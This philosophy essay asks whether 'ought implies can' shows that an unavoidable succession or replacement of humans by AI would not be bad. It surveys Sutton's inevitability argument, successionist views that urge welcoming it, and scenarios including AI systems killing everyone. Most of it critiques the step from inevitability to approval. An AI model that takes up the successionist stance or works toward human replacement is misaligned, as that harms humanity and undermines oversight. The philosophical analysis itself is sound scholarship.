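# Ought implies can, and whether an unavoidable replacement of humans by AI could still be bad

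## Duties, values and a future nobody can prevent

"Ought implies can" is the principle in moral philosophy that a person ought to do something only if they can do it, so nobody has a duty to hold back the tide. The principle now comes up in debates about artificial intelligence because some computer scientists believe that AI succession is inevitable. AI succession means that AI systems take over from humans as the most capable and powerful beings, whether or not humans survive. If nobody can prevent that future, nobody seems to have a duty to prevent it. People who reason this way often go on to say that such a future would not be bad, that nobody has reason to mourn it, or that humans should welcome it. Those claims are about value and feeling, and a principle about duty doesn't obviously support them.

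### Sutton's argument

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, has given a compact argument that succession is coming whatever anyone wants. Sutton won the 2024 Turing Award, often described as the Nobel Prize of computing, and is a founder of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program finds out by trial and error which actions earn it rewards. He set out the argument in September 2025 for the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, an interview mostly about the limits of language models. It has four steps:

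1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single dominant point of view, and there is no consensus about how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence. They will go on to superintelligence, which far exceeds it.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Sutton said that together these make succession inevitable, either to AI or to humans augmented by AI. He immediately added that succession could still have good, less good or bad outcomes. He said he was trying to be realistic about where we are and to ask how we should feel about it.

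Patel told Sutton that he agreed with all four steps and what they imply, but was still uneasy. He said that a Russian in the 1900s might have thought the tsar was governing badly, and would still have been wise to ask what kind of change was on offer before supporting it. He wanted people to steer AI, as far as they can, so that the change is good for humans. Sutton instead encouraged people to think positively about succession, for reasons to do with science and the history of the universe. He suspected that we can choose whether to see the AIs as our offspring and feel proud, or as strangers and feel horrified. The two men therefore accepted the same argument but disagreed about what to do and how to feel.

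Sutton has linked inevitability and approval more closely in his lectures. *Experience beats knowledge* (2025), a National University of Singapore report on a talk he gave that June, says he called AI the inevitable next step in the development of the universe and predicted that the outcome would be an "unalloyed good". The Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) reports that he went through the same four points in Shanghai that September and urged his audience to embrace AI with courage and pride. In *The future of AI* (2026), the abstract for a talk at UCLA the following February, Sutton wrote that people can view AI as the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe, "in which case" they should embrace it.

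People draw four different conclusions from the claim that succession is inevitable: that no one has a duty to prevent it, that it would not be bad, that no one should mourn it, and that everyone should welcome it. None of these follows from inevitability alone. Identifying what kind of claim each one is helps show what further premise it needs.

### Duty, value and attitude

Suppose an earthquake strikes a coastal town at night and kills 300 people, and nobody could have prevented it.

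"The mayor ought to have stopped the earthquake" is a deontic claim, meaning one about what someone must, may or must not do. It is false, and the obvious explanation is that mayors can't stop earthquakes. "The mayor ought to have enforced the building code" is also deontic, and could easily be true.

"It is terrible that the earthquake killed 300 people" is an evaluative claim. Such claims are about how good or bad something is, whether or not anyone can change it. In *Good and Ought in Argumentation*, Soria Ruiz (2022) made a similar distinction between evaluative words, which refer to value, and deontic words, which refer to obligations, permissions and prohibitions.

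The grief of the people who lost someone is fitting, which in philosophy means that its object merits it, as danger merits fear. Whether an attitude is fitting doesn't depend on whether it is useful. A widow's grief fits her loss even if it ruins her sleep and brings nobody back. Cheerfulness might help a rescue worker dig faster, but 300 deaths don't merit it.

Christine Tappolet's *The normativity of evaluative concepts* collects the main differences between concepts of value and concepts of duty. Values come in degrees, so one disaster can be worse than another, but nobody says that one act is a bit more obligatory than another. Some duties do take priority over others, and someone forced to choose between lying and killing ought to lie, but Tappolet counts that as a ranking of duties rather than a difference in degree. Values also apply to nearly everything, including people, actions,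 objects and states of affairs, while duties typically fall on agents. An earthquake can therefore be bad even though it can't break a rule. Finally, many evaluative words are closely related to words for feelings, as "admirable" is to "admiration" and "contemptible" is to "contempt", but "obligatory" is not.

Her last difference is about conflict and directly involves "ought implies can". Suppose twins are drowning too far apart for one rescuer to reach both. It seems that the rescuer ought to save the first twin, O(p), and ought to save the second, O(q). If two duties always add up to a duty to do both, a rule philosophers call agglomeration, then the rescuer ought to save both, O(p and q). If ought also implies can, the rescuer is able to save both. This contradicts the fact that the rescuer can't reach both, so we have to reject one of the duties, agglomeration, or "ought implies can".

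Values don't produce a similar contradiction, because a thing can be good without being possible. A week by the sea would be good, and so would the same week in the mountains, even though nobody can have both. Agglomeration fails for values too, as Tappolet argued with an example in the spirit of Bernard Williams, in which marrying Pierre might be desirable and so might marrying Paul, but marrying both might be a nightmare.

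Some philosophers have denied that statements of duty and statements of value form two separate families. Rudolf Carnap, whom Tappolet quotes, held in 1935 that a value statement is only a command in misleading grammar, so that "killing is bad" amounts to "don't kill". If Carnap was right, calling an unpreventable event bad is like issuing an order that nobody could obey, and inevitability would undercut talk of value just as it seems to undercut talk of duty. But people call earthquakes bad all the time without giving orders to anyone, which is a fair reason to think that Carnap was wrong about such cases.

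A different proposal, which goes back to Franz Brentano in 1889, is that something is good if and only if it is fitting to approve of it. If that's right, anyone who admits that an unavoidable outcome is bad has also admitted that some negative attitude towards it is fitting. It wouldn't settle whether that attitude is disapproval, grief or something else. Tappolet treated the proposal as a serious option that philosophers still argue about.

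### The missing premises

Separating the three kinds of claim makes it easier to state which premises someone would have to add to "nobody can prevent succession" to reach each conclusion.

| Conclusion | Kind of claim | Premise that would get there |
|---|---|---|
| No one has a duty to prevent succession | Deontic | People have a duty to do only what they can do |
| Succession would not be bad | Evaluative | An outcome is bad only if someone can bring about a better one |
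| No one should mourn it | About attitudes | Grief is fitting only for what someone could have prevented |
| Everyone should welcome it | About attitudes | Whatever is bound to happen merits a welcome |

The premise in the top row is "ought implies can", which means that if a person ought to do A, then that person can do A. It follows that if a person can't do A, then it is not true that he or she ought to do A. So if nobody can prevent succession, it is not true that anybody ought to prevent it. This reasoning is valid, but philosophers disagree about whether the principle is true.

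Even if nobody can prevent succession, "ought implies can" shows only that nobody has a duty to prevent it. People may well be able to delay it, make it gentler or decline to work on it, or at least do some of these. Jan Kulveit (2025), in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, quoted an essay by Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil which claims that the future of AI is already written. In their view, the only real choice is whether to hasten the technological revolution ourselves or wait for others to start it. But people can have duties about that choice too, and "ought implies can" doesn't permit anyone to hasten something merely because no one can stop it.

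The evaluative premise looks much weaker. It implies that the earthquake wasn't bad, since nobody could have brought about anything better. Tappolet called the evaluative counterpart of "ought implies can" "clearly false", because many things are desirable or good but impossible. She didn't argue the point at length, and her examples concern goods that nobody can have, which is a slightly different matter from bad things that nobody can avoid. Still, the earthquake suggests that she was right about the crude version. Someone might defend a more careful version by granting that pain and violent death are bad no matter what, but holding that merely missing out on a good is a loss only if the good was somehow attainable. That is harder to dismiss, and it matters here because one thing people fear about succession is that humanity would miss out on a long future.

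The families in the coastal town are a counterexample to the premise about mourning as it stands. Someone could argue less directly that grief is fitting only for what is bad, and that grief for an unavoidable succession isn't fitting because such a succession isn't bad. But that argument relies on the evaluative premise and so has all the same problems.

"Ought implies can" cannot fill the gap by itself either. *'Ought Implies Can'*, a paper on the principle's logical form, treats the things a person ought to do as actions, not emotions, beliefs or other mental states. People do say things like "you ought not to feel guilty". Tappolet's explanation was that people have some indirect influence over what they feel, so talk of duty can apply to feelings. A person might be able to keep grief in check by staying busy, and might even owe it to their children to try. But a duty to manage grief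 doesn't make the grief a mistake about its object.

That leaves the advice to welcome succession, which Sutton introduces with "in which case". The advice probably owes more of its appeal to the words "next big step in the development of the universe" than to "inevitable", because most people hear a step in a development as a step forward. If succession really is a step forward, then the improvement, rather than the inevitability, is the reason to be glad of it. Kulveit suggested a psychological reason why people confuse the two. They want to be on the winning side, so they feel pressure to embrace whatever seems bound to win. He said he was explaining why such ideas spread, not judging whether they are true. Someone might feel that pressure and still be right, for other reasons, that the successors deserve a welcome.

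### What would be unavoidable, and for whom

"Succession" covers some very different futures. Here, "replacement" means AI succession in which humans die out. Sutton's conclusion is about who ends up with resources and power. It doesn't address extinction, and it explicitly includes augmented humans among the possible successors. Someone can therefore accept all four of his steps without accepting that replacement is inevitable.

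AI could replace humans without making them extinct. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist in Toronto, has warned of a future in which AI quietly outcompetes people throughout society, including at work, in decision-making and as company, without a sudden takeover. Humans in such a future would be alive but would no longer have much influence over what happens. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Are humans becoming obsolete?*, a summary of his argument, adds that the outcome isn't inevitable and that he wants people to act together against it.

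*Alignment and succession*, an essay hostile to people who favour succession, draws a related distinction between "control successionism" and "experiential successionism". The control version is the view that human judgement should not steer the future. Its mildest form, which the essay treats as entirely reasonable, amounts to hoping that AI will make possible institutions that are harder to corrupt than human bureaucracies. The experiential version is the view that a universe with no humans or other organic life, only AIs with experiences of their own, would have moral worth and could be better than a human future. A person could hold the control view and be appalled by the experiential one. Both views are about what would be good, but predictions about what will happen can be divided in the same way.

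An outcome is unavoidable in kind if some version of it will happen whatever anyone does, and unavoidable in every detail if one particular version will. Death is unavoidable in kind, but no one concludes that it makes no difference whether a person dies at nine or at ninety, or in agony or asleep.

Sutton claimed only that some form of succession is unavoidable. He told Patel that people should try to make the future good while recognising the limits of their control, and that any change should be voluntary rather than imposed. Patel compared this to raising children, since parents can't dictate a child's career but can try to bring up someone honest who will refuse to do harm. Kulveit pointed out that people easily go from defending the modest claim that some form of succession may happen, and may even be desirable, to arguing as if they had shown that the forms likely to arrive without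 any effort at prevention are good.

Whether an outcome is unavoidable also depends on which agents we mean and from what time, because the word means that nothing those agents can do from then on would prevent it. A flood can be unavoidable for a farmer on Tuesday even though the water board could have prevented it the year before.

People, including those who build AI, disagree about whether any of this is beyond human control. Beatrice Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported on "Pacing the Frontier", a July 2026 open letter whose signatories want the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that becomes necessary. In November Dario Amodei (2026), who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that stopping or pausing is neither feasible nor desirable, but that developers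 must slow down, and he proposed laws to that end. A person could back both proposals and still believe that Sutton is right about the long run, because slowing AI development is not the same as preventing it.

### Three futures

A simplified example separates these questions. Suppose the long-term future could go in three ways, each with a number for how good it would be overall.

| Future | Value | Can anyone still bring it about? |
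|---|---|---|
| Humans continue | 100 | No |
| Peaceful replacement | 60 | Yes |
| Violent replacement | 10 | Yes |

Suppose there are three possible futures. In the first, humanity carries on indefinitely. In the second, people freely choose to have fewer children over several generations until they have none, and AI systems carry on after them. In the third, AI systems kill everyone. If nothing humanity could do together from today onwards would secure the first future, some form of replacement is unavoidable, but violent replacement can still be avoided.

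The numbers are stipulated rather than measured, and some people would doubt that a single scale could rank futures as different as these. They are also only comparative. A score of 60 means that peaceful replacement is 40 points worse than humans continuing and 50 points better than violent replacement, but peaceful replacement could still be either good or bad in absolute terms.

If ought implies can, no one has a duty to bring about the future worth 100. That still leaves the choice between the futures worth 60 and 10, where the 50 points at stake are more than the 40 that are out of reach. The principle doesn't excuse a government or a group of engineers that could tip the outcome towards the peaceful version but fails to do so.

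The values don't depend on the right-hand column. If someone discovered that humanity could continue after all, the "No" would become a "Yes" and the 100 would stay the same. Peaceful replacement is the best available outcome, but it is still 40 points worse than humanity continuing. People who agree on every figure in the table can still disagree about whether that shortfall is a loss, or is bad, when no one could have prevented it, because they disagree about what it takes for something to be bad.

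Feelings can be mixed in the same way. Someone living through the peaceful version might feel both relief at escaping the violent one and sorrow that humanity was ending. These feelings are consistent because they rest on different comparisons, one with the violent version and the other with a future in which humanity survives.

If peaceful replacement were ruled out, violent replacement would be the only future left, and so inevitable. If people should welcome whatever is inevitable, they should then welcome violent replacement, which hardly anyone would accept. Someone might instead think the table has the values wrong and that peaceful replacement deserves 120, because the successors would be so much wiser or happier than we are. That person does have a reason to welcome it, and would have the same reason even if humanity could prevent it.

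## Why many philosophers hold that no one is obliged to do the impossible

The step from "nobody can prevent replacement" to "nobody has a duty to prevent it" depends on "ought implies can", so it is only as strong as the case for that principle. Henne, Chituc and colleagues (2016) reject the principle in *An Empirical Refutation of 'Ought' Implies 'Can'*, but they count Immanuel Kant, Henry Sidgwick, G. E. Moore and Derek Parfit among the philosophers who have accepted it.

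### The deduction

People mostly use the principle in reverse, to get from what someone can't do to what they have no duty to do. Bassford, in *Ought Implies Can or Could Have*, imagines that a burglar has tied a man called Ray to a chair. A friend looks in through the window and tells Ray that he ought to call the police. Ray answers that he can't, because he is tied to the chair. His reasoning seems to be:

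1. A person ought to do something only if he or she can do it.
2. Ray can't call the police.
3. So it is not the case that Ray ought to call the police.

Logicians call this step contraposition. The argument about replacement puts everyone in Ray's position:

1. For every agent S, if S ought to prevent replacement, then S can prevent replacement.
2. No agent can prevent replacement.
3. So no agent ought to prevent replacement.

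The second premise is that replacement is unavoidable, and it has to be true for every agent that could have a duty to prevent replacement. If humanity as a whole counts as an agent, it isn't enough that no single person could prevent it alone.

The premises must also specify a time, because people gain and lose both duties and abilities, as Vranas (2007) points out in *I Ought, Therefore I Can*. In the morning you can still keep an evening appointment in another city, but once you miss your afternoon flight, you can't. His version of the principle therefore links a duty at a given time to an ability at that same time. If replacement becomes unavoidable in 2060, nobody in 2060 has a duty to prevent it, but people in 2050 could still have prevented it and may have failed in a duty to do so. Showing that people today have no such duty requires showing that replacement is already unavoidable,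 which is a stronger claim than that it will eventually happen.

### From Roman law to Kant

Roman lawyers had a maxim, *impossibilium nulla obligatio est*, meaning there is no obligation to do the impossible. Scholars have also found the idea in the early Christian writers Pelagius and Augustine, but philosophers usually associate it with Kant, who wrote that "duty commands nothing but what we can do".

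Kant often inferred that people can do something from the fact that they ought to do it. In one example, a ruler threatens to execute a man unless he gives false testimony. The man may not be sure that he would be brave enough to refuse, but Kant thought he must admit that he could, because he knows that he ought to. Kant argued for God and immortality in a similar way. He held that we have a duty to promote the highest good, a world in which everyone is virtuous and happiness matches virtue. He concluded that such a world must be possible, and he thought it was possible only if God exists and souls are immortal.

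Someone could make the same Kantian argument about replacement. If people ought to prevent it, and ought implies can, then they can prevent it, so it isn't unavoidable. This is as valid as the reverse argument, that people have no obligation to prevent replacement because they can't, so choosing between them depends on which premise we have better grounds to believe. The Kantian argument looks weak here because whether anyone can stop AI systems from replacing humans depends on facts about technology and politics, which we don't learn by reflecting on our duties.

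Stern (2004), in *Does 'Ought' Imply 'Can'?*, argued that Kant held a weaker principle than the one some modern philosophers use. According to Stern, Kant held only that we have no obligation to do what we can't do, which leaves open whether such an act would be right. On the stronger version, an act can't be right if it is beyond human capacities. James Griffin used this against utilitarianism, which holds that the right act is the one that maximises everyone's wellbeing, counted impartially. Griffin thought people can neither work out what this requires nor be impartial enough to do it, and concluded that utilitarianism doesn't give a standard of right and wrong.

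Samuel Kahn, in *Some Contemporary Issues about Ought Implies Can*, objects that Stern neglects how often Kant argued from inability to the absence of a duty. Kant said, for instance, that there is no duty to love, because nobody can love at will. Kahn is right about the passage, but his objection leaves Stern's main point mostly intact. Kant, as Stern reads him, can accept that if having a duty requires being able to carry it out, people who can't carry it out don't have it. Stern resisted the further step from "nobody has a duty to do this" to "doing this wouldn't be right". Even Stern's weaker principle is enough for the deduction about replacement, which is only about duty. It isn't enough to show that saving humanity is no longer even a worthy ideal.

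### Deliberation, blame and excuses

Kant gave little argument for the principle itself. Later philosophers have argued for it, but their arguments support different versions. Bassford, following Alex King, describes "ought implies can" as a family of principles that differ in the meanings of "ought", "implies" and "can", and in whose duties, which acts and what times they cover.

R. M. Hare's argument is about deliberation, or working out what to do. In a 1963 passage quoted in Bradley's *Ought-Implies-Can in Context* (2024), Hare imagines that a gale is driving him onto the French coast and that he has no control over whether he lands there. He can still ask "Shall I land in France?" as a request for a forecast, but not as a practical question, because he has nothing to decide. Hare thought that asking whether one ought to do something is also a practical question, so he can't sensibly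 ask whether he ought to land.

The argument depends on "ought" being the word we use to answer questions about what to do. Bradley accepts the principle for that deliberative "ought" but rejects it for the "ought" that expresses an ideal. Hare also stipulated that he obviously had no control. A passenger below deck who thinks the captain can still steer may sensibly deliberate about where to land. Hare's example therefore shows most clearly that we can't deliberate about what we know we can't control. More argument is needed to rule out duties that people don't know they can't carry out.

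A related argument is that telling people to do what they can't is pointless. But Walter Sinnott-Armstrong has observed that a pointless remark can still be true. Telling Ray to call the police is useless to him, but that alone doesn't make it false that he ought to call them.

Many people find an argument from blame more persuasive, because it seems wrong to blame someone for what they couldn't help. Stern accepted this, but argued that it shows only that blame implies can. We can judge that someone did wrong but isn't to blame. If so, the argument would show that people couldn't be blamed for failing to prevent an unavoidable replacement by AI, but not that they had no duty to prevent it.

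David Copp uses an example to argue that inability removes the requirement itself. Aurelia sees a man drowning, but sharks in the water would attack her and stop her from reaching him. She can't rescue him, and Copp thought this seems enough to show that morality doesn't require her to. "Ought implies can" would explain why. Bradley calls this the argument from excuses. Its weakness is that Aurelia might merely have an excuse, in which case she would have failed in a duty without being to blame for it. People often admit wrongdoing when they give an excuse, as when someone says "I shouldn't have shouted, but I was exhausted."

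Most people wouldn't describe her that way, and a variation that Vranas discusses helps to explain why. In it, Aurelia doesn't know about the sharks and stays on the beach because she doesn't like getting wet. She deserves blame for that decision. According to Vranas, she still had no duty to rescue the man, in the sense of "duty" that depends on the facts rather than on what she believes. This is a case of blame without duty, whereas Stern described duty without blame, so Copp's example can't just be a restatement of the argument from blame. It does rely on our intuitions about cases in which the inability is nobody's fault, and critics think that cases in which people make themselves unable to do something are different.

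### Reasons

Streumer (2018), in *I Ought to Reply, So I Can*, gives three arguments that there can be a reason for a person to do something only if that person can do it. He uses "reason" to mean a consideration that counts in favour of an act and that the person should take into account in deliberating. His claim is broader than "ought implies can", which follows from it if people ought to do only what they have some reason to do.

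In the first, he considers whether Jane, an ordinary human being, has a reason to travel back in time and prevent the crusades, slavery and the two world wars. He thinks she plainly doesn't. We could explain this by saying that she can't do it, which would also explain why she has no reason to get to the other side of the world within thirty seconds to prevent a plane crash, or to develop medicines against all known diseases by the end of the week. This is simpler than saying that there are no reasons to do what would require time travel, because we would then need a different restriction for each of the other cases, and there would always be more cases to add.

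Streumer's second argument is that a person who can't perform a particular act is in the same position regarding that act as a table is regarding all acts. There are no reasons for a table to do anything, because it can't act, so there is no reason for the person to perform that act. The obvious objection is that tables lack reasons because they aren't rational and have no intentions. Streumer answers with the example of Kate, who is irreversibly paralysed but still rational. If only rationality and intentions mattered, there could be reasons for Kate to do many things that she can't do, which he finds implausible.

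The third argument is about what people would conclude if there were reasons to do the impossible. Slavery and the world wars caused enormous suffering, so reasons to travel back in time and prevent them would outweigh nearly everything else. Anyone who deliberated properly would almost always conclude that they should try to do so. Since deliberation shouldn't have such a pointless result, Streumer infers that there are no such reasons.

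Henne and the same colleagues, joined by J. Semler, rejected the starting point in 2018. They argued that Jane does have a reason to prevent slavery, because if she somehow became able to prevent it and did, nobody would say she had acted without reason. Streumer replied that she would have a reason in that situation but doesn't have one now. He also conceded that the first argument has no force for anyone who thinks Jane has a reason to travel through time.

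Ulrike Heuer proposed, as a compromise, that someone can have a reason to do the impossible as long as they can take efficient steps towards it. Streumer (2010), in *Reasons, impossibility and efficient steps*, argued that her examples don't undermine his view. The disagreement matters for replacement because someone who can't prevent it may still be able to postpone it by a century, and that partial progress may be worthwhile. Heuer could treat the delay as a step towards preventing replacement, while Streumer can say that the person has a reason only to postpone it.

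Streumer's claim would affect the debate more than "ought implies can" alone. If he is right and replacement is unavoidable, people have no reason to prevent it, let alone a duty. But his definition of a reason includes a role in deliberation, which makes it easier to conclude that there can be no reason to do the impossible. Critics who use "reason" for anything that counts in favour of an act, whether or not it could help anyone decide, will be harder to persuade.

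### Vranas's defence

Vranas also gets to duty by way of reasons, but more directly:

1. If an agent has an obligation to do something, the agent has a reason to do it.
2. If an agent has a reason to do something, doing it is a potential action of that agent.
3. If doing something is a potential action of an agent, the agent can do it.
4. So if an agent has an obligation to do something, the agent can do it.

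The argument is valid. The third premise is true by definition, because Vranas uses "potential action" to mean something the agent can do. Lifting a truck with his bare hands is a conceivable action for him but not a potential one. The first premise is modest, since it requires only that every obligation comes with some reason, not a decisive one. The argument therefore depends mainly on the second premise. Vranas thinks it is close to a tautology that reasons for action are reasons for potential actions, just as reasons for belief are reasons for potential beliefs. But he admits that this premise may be even more controversial than "ought implies can" itself. An opponent who thinks that Jane has a reason to prevent slavery will reject it.

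Vranas does have an argument against such opponents. If people had a reason to do whatever would be good for them, even when they couldn't do it, someone under nuclear attack would have a reason to make the missile vanish by waving at it. Like Streumer's examples, this case challenges anyone who allows reasons to do the impossible to say which ones they allow.

Vranas holds that the principle is true in virtue of the concepts involved and that it covers every obligation, including those that a weightier obligation overrides. He limits what it excuses by counting a great deal as something a person can do. You can beat a chess player who usually beats you, and you can do things that terrify you or would kill you. The principle would therefore not release anyone from the duty to prevent replacement merely because the chance of success was small or the attempt would ruin them.

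### What does not follow

If ought implies can and nobody can prevent replacement, then nobody has a duty to prevent it. This is easy to confuse with the claim that people have a duty not to prevent it, which doesn't follow. If you have no duty to learn the cello, that doesn't give you a duty to avoid learning it. With O(p) again standing for a duty to do p, and p for preventing replacement, the first claim is not-O(p) and the second is O(not-p).

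If replacement is unavoidable, there may be no duty either to prevent it or to let it happen. Vranas (2018), in *I Ought, Therefore I Can Obey*, defends a companion principle, that we have an obligation only if things could turn out in a way that violates it. In his example, you have promised a friend that his terminally ill dog will be dead by midnight. At noon you give the dog a fast poison that has no antidote. The dog's death is then inevitable, and Vranas thinks you no longer have the obligation, because there is nothing more for you to do. If he is right, nobody can have a duty not to prevent an unavoidable replacement, since nobody could break it. Nor could anyone have a duty to ensure that replacement happens at some point. Someone who says that humanity is morally bound to hand over to AI therefore can't also say that replacement will happen whatever anyone does, unless the duty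 is about how or when.

"Ought implies can" does not rule out a duty to avoid causing an inevitable replacement or bringing it forward. Vranas calls an outcome inevitable for an agent if it would happen whichever of their available actions they took. Replacement could be inevitable in this sense for an engineer whose colleagues would finish the work without her, but her own part in it is not, because she can resign. She can therefore have a duty not to take part. Similarly, a guard who shoots a prisoner the night before his execution can't defend himself by saying that the prisoner was going to die at dawn.

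Someone who can't do something can still have a duty to try. Kahn discusses Meg, who sees a child in the path of traffic and runs to help, but gets a cramp and can't reach the child. On his reading of Kant, Meg had no duty to rescue the child, because she couldn't, but she did have a duty to try. Losing an ability can also create a duty to try. Vranas suggests that someone who misses the flight to a friend's wedding loses the duty to attend but plausibly gains a duty to try to make attending possible again.

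Some attempts aren't worth making, and nobody has a duty to try to travel through time. Stern also takes Kant to hold that telling people to try to be benevolent would be meaningless if they were incapable of benevolence. But Meg didn't know about the cramp when she started running, and people who think replacement is unavoidable could be wrong. As long as there is reasonable doubt, the claim that nobody can prevent replacement is a poor reason for refusing to try.

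The principle that no one is obliged to do the impossible doesn't imply anything about whether replacement would be good or bad. In *Beyond Ought-Implies-Can*, Vranas (2024) argues that something can be morally required without being required of anyone. He imagines a town that bans dogs from its courthouse because its only judge is severely allergic to them. The one official responsible for enforcing the ban has died, and the mayor hasn't yet appointed a successor. According to Vranas, it is still obligatory that there be no dogs in the courthouse, although nobody currently has a duty to remove a stray. By the same reasoning, perhaps humanity ought to survive even if nobody has a duty to ensure it.

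Judgements of good and bad depend even less on what anyone can do, as the example of the earthquake in the coastal town showed. Even Streumer's argument about time travel relies on the premise that slavery and the world wars were terrible, although nobody alive today can prevent them.

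## Why critics say an obligation can outlast the ability to meet it

Critics of "ought implies can" mostly argue from cases where it seems someone still ought to do something they can't do. One genuine case would refute the principle, because it allows no exceptions. Defenders therefore have to explain away every such case, and some have changed the principle to do so.

### Adams at the cinema

Walter Sinnott-Armstrong published the best-known case in 1984. Adams promises at noon to meet Brown at six. At five he goes to see a film because he feels like it, knowing that the cinema is 65 minutes from the meeting place and he won't be able to arrive on time. If ought implies can, then from five o'clock Adams no longer ought to meet Brown at six. Sinnott-Armstrong found this so implausible that he rejected the principle, and experiments that Henne and colleagues discuss suggest that many people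 would agree with him.

Brennan and Southwood (2007), in *Feasibility in Action and Attitude*, explain why the case is troubling. At five to five, Adams had a duty to meet Brown. The only change since then is that he has knowingly made himself unable to do so, and he therefore seems to profit from his own wrongdoing.

Frances Howard-Snyder suggested revising the principle so that a person ought to do something only if there is some time, possibly in the past, at which they can do it. Adams could have kept his promise until 4:55, so at 5:30 he may still have a duty to keep it. Brennan and Southwood object with a variation in which Adams sets off at 4:55 to meet Brown, but slips and breaks his leg. It seems clear that he no longer ought to be there at six. The original principle explains why, but the revised one doesn't, because he could have made it just before he fell.

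This objection isn't decisive. Howard-Snyder's principle gives only a necessary condition for having a duty, so she can agree that the broken leg cancels the duty as long as something else explains why. The obvious explanation is fault, since Adams chose to see the film but fell by accident. Bradley includes fault in one of his several senses of "ought". He thinks that when people use the word to assign blame, inability excuses a person unless they are to blame for it.

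Bassford defends a similar repair, "ought implies can or could have", where "could have" refers back to the moment the person took on the duty. He objects that under the ordinary principle, a duty disappears once the person can't meet it. A promise normally stops binding because a weightier duty overrides it or the other person releases you, and neither happens in cases like that of Adams. But his repair doesn't easily cover people who could never have done what they took on. Margo orders a five-dollar coffee after deliberately leaving her wallet at home, so she can't pay at any point after ordering. Bassford answers that she has only a prima facie duty to pay, one that carries some weight but isn't what she ought to do all things considered. This is hard to accept, because nothing seems to outweigh that duty.

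Brennan and Southwood prefer to keep the original principle and distinguish two meanings of the sentence "Adams ought to meet Brown at six". It can mean that it ought to be the case that they meet, or that Adams ought to go and meet Brown. The principle covers only the second meaning. To test that meaning, they imagine Adams asking for advice at 5:45. After scolding him, you might tell him to ring Brown and apologise, or to turn up at Brown's house the next day with wine and chocolates. You wouldn't tell him to be at the meeting place by six.

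Sinnott-Armstrong can agree about the advice, since he thinks a pointless remark can still be true. So defenders also have to explain what Adams did wrong without relying on a duty that lasts past five o'clock.

Vranas offers such an explanation using a man who has promised to marry a woman in Boston at 9:00 and boards a plane to Seattle at 8:30. Until he boards, he has a duty to be at the wedding, and so a duty not to do anything that would make him miss it. He breaks that second duty by boarding, and he is to blame for boarding and for the bad consequences, including the woman's humiliation. Some critics say that boarding is blameworthy only because missing the wedding is. But suppose she phones just after he boards and calls the wedding off. He is still to blame for boarding, even though he is no longer to blame for missing the wedding.

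Both sides also agree that such duties end eventually, since at 9:01 nobody has a duty to be anywhere by 9:00. They disagree about whether the duty ends when the person becomes unable to fulfil it or when the deadline passes. Vranas argues for the earlier time with another example. You have promised to return a friend's rare book by nine, but you left it in a distant country. At 8:30 you get the chance to buy the only other copy, which your friend would be almost as glad to have. You plainly ought to buy it and give it to your friend. If the old duty were still in force, you would have to give your friend both copies by nine, which is absurd. A critic could reply that the two duties aren't independent, because handing over the second copy is a way of making up for failing to return the first. Still, the example shows that you can owe a substitute before the original deadline.

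Debts raise the same question in law. If a thief robs a debtor ten minutes before a loan is due, Vranas would say that the duty to repay on time is replaced by a duty to repay as soon as possible. Wilmot-Smith, a legal philosopher, has argued that legal obligations don't require ability, and that a legal system is better for allowing impossible ones. *Legal Obligation and Ability* disputes this and adds that his case against "ought implies can" would fail even if he were right about what makes a legal system better. That seems fair, because lawmakers can have good reasons to hold a debtor to the original date whether or not the debtor is doing anything morally wrong.

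### Tied to a tree

In Michael Stocker's 1971 example, a man is prevented from doing his duty through no fault of his own. He rightly believes that he ought to pick up broken glass from a path that barefoot children use, but some of the children lasso him and tie him to a tree. Stocker observed that the man has grounds for complaint, because the children are stopping him from doing something he ought to do. The complaint sounds true, but if ought implies can, it seems that it never could be, because once the children have tied him up, he no longer ought to pick up the glass.

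One reply is that duties come with unspoken conditions, so his duty was to clear the glass unless something like this happened. Brennan and Southwood reject this reply because it would make no sense to complain that the children stopped him from doing his duty. The children would have stopped him only from doing what would have been his duty if they hadn't stopped him.

They suggest instead that he had a pro tanto duty, one that other considerations can defeat, and that the rope dissolved it. To tell whether a duty has dissolved, they ask whether the person who doesn't act on it owes anyone a justification and an apology. Suppose a small boy cuts his foot while the man is still tied up. It might be kind to explain to the boy's parents what happened, but the man has nothing to justify. If he had instead left the glass because he was busy clearing unexploded shells, the duty would have been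 outweighed rather than dissolved, and by this test he would still owe them a justification. His complaint is legitimate as long as he means that the children are stopping him from acting on the duty he had.

The test relies on the idea that anyone who fails in a duty owes an apology. Someone who thinks the man failed in his duty but has a perfect excuse won't accept that idea. People also apologise for things they couldn't help, as a careful driver would after skidding on ice and injuring a pedestrian. Vranas thinks many such apologies only express regret. Someone who says "I'm sorry you had to wait, I was unconscious in hospital" isn't admitting wrongdoing. He is surely right about the hospital case, but the driver's case is harder, because many drivers would feel they owed the pedestrian more than regret, even if nobody blamed them.

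### Compulsion

Peter Graham's *'Ought' and Ability* (2011) argues against the principle from the ethics of using force. To illustrate, suppose a surgeon has a compulsion he can't resist and is about to kill a healthy patient for her organs, which would save five other people. Many people would say a bystander may use force to stop him. Graham thinks such judgements help to show whether the person we would be stopping is acting permissibly. If the surgeon were doing nothing wrong, it would be hard to see what entitled the bystander to attack him, especially as the five will then die. So the surgeon ought to refrain from killing her, even though he can't.

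Littlejohn (2012), in *Does 'Ought' Still Imply 'Can'?*, replied that non-consequentialists, who think the rightness of an act depends on more than its results, can accept Graham's judgements about force and still keep the principle. They can say, for example, that the bystander may act because the patient has a right not to be killed for her organs, whatever the surgeon can or can't control. But rights usually come paired with duties, so if the patient has this right, we would normally say the surgeon has a duty not to kill her. Defenders of the principle therefore have to say that a right can exist without the matching duty when someone has no control over what they do. There is some independent reason to think so. If the wind blows a man off a roof and he falls towards you, he does nothing wrong, but many people think you may protect yourself even if that injures him.

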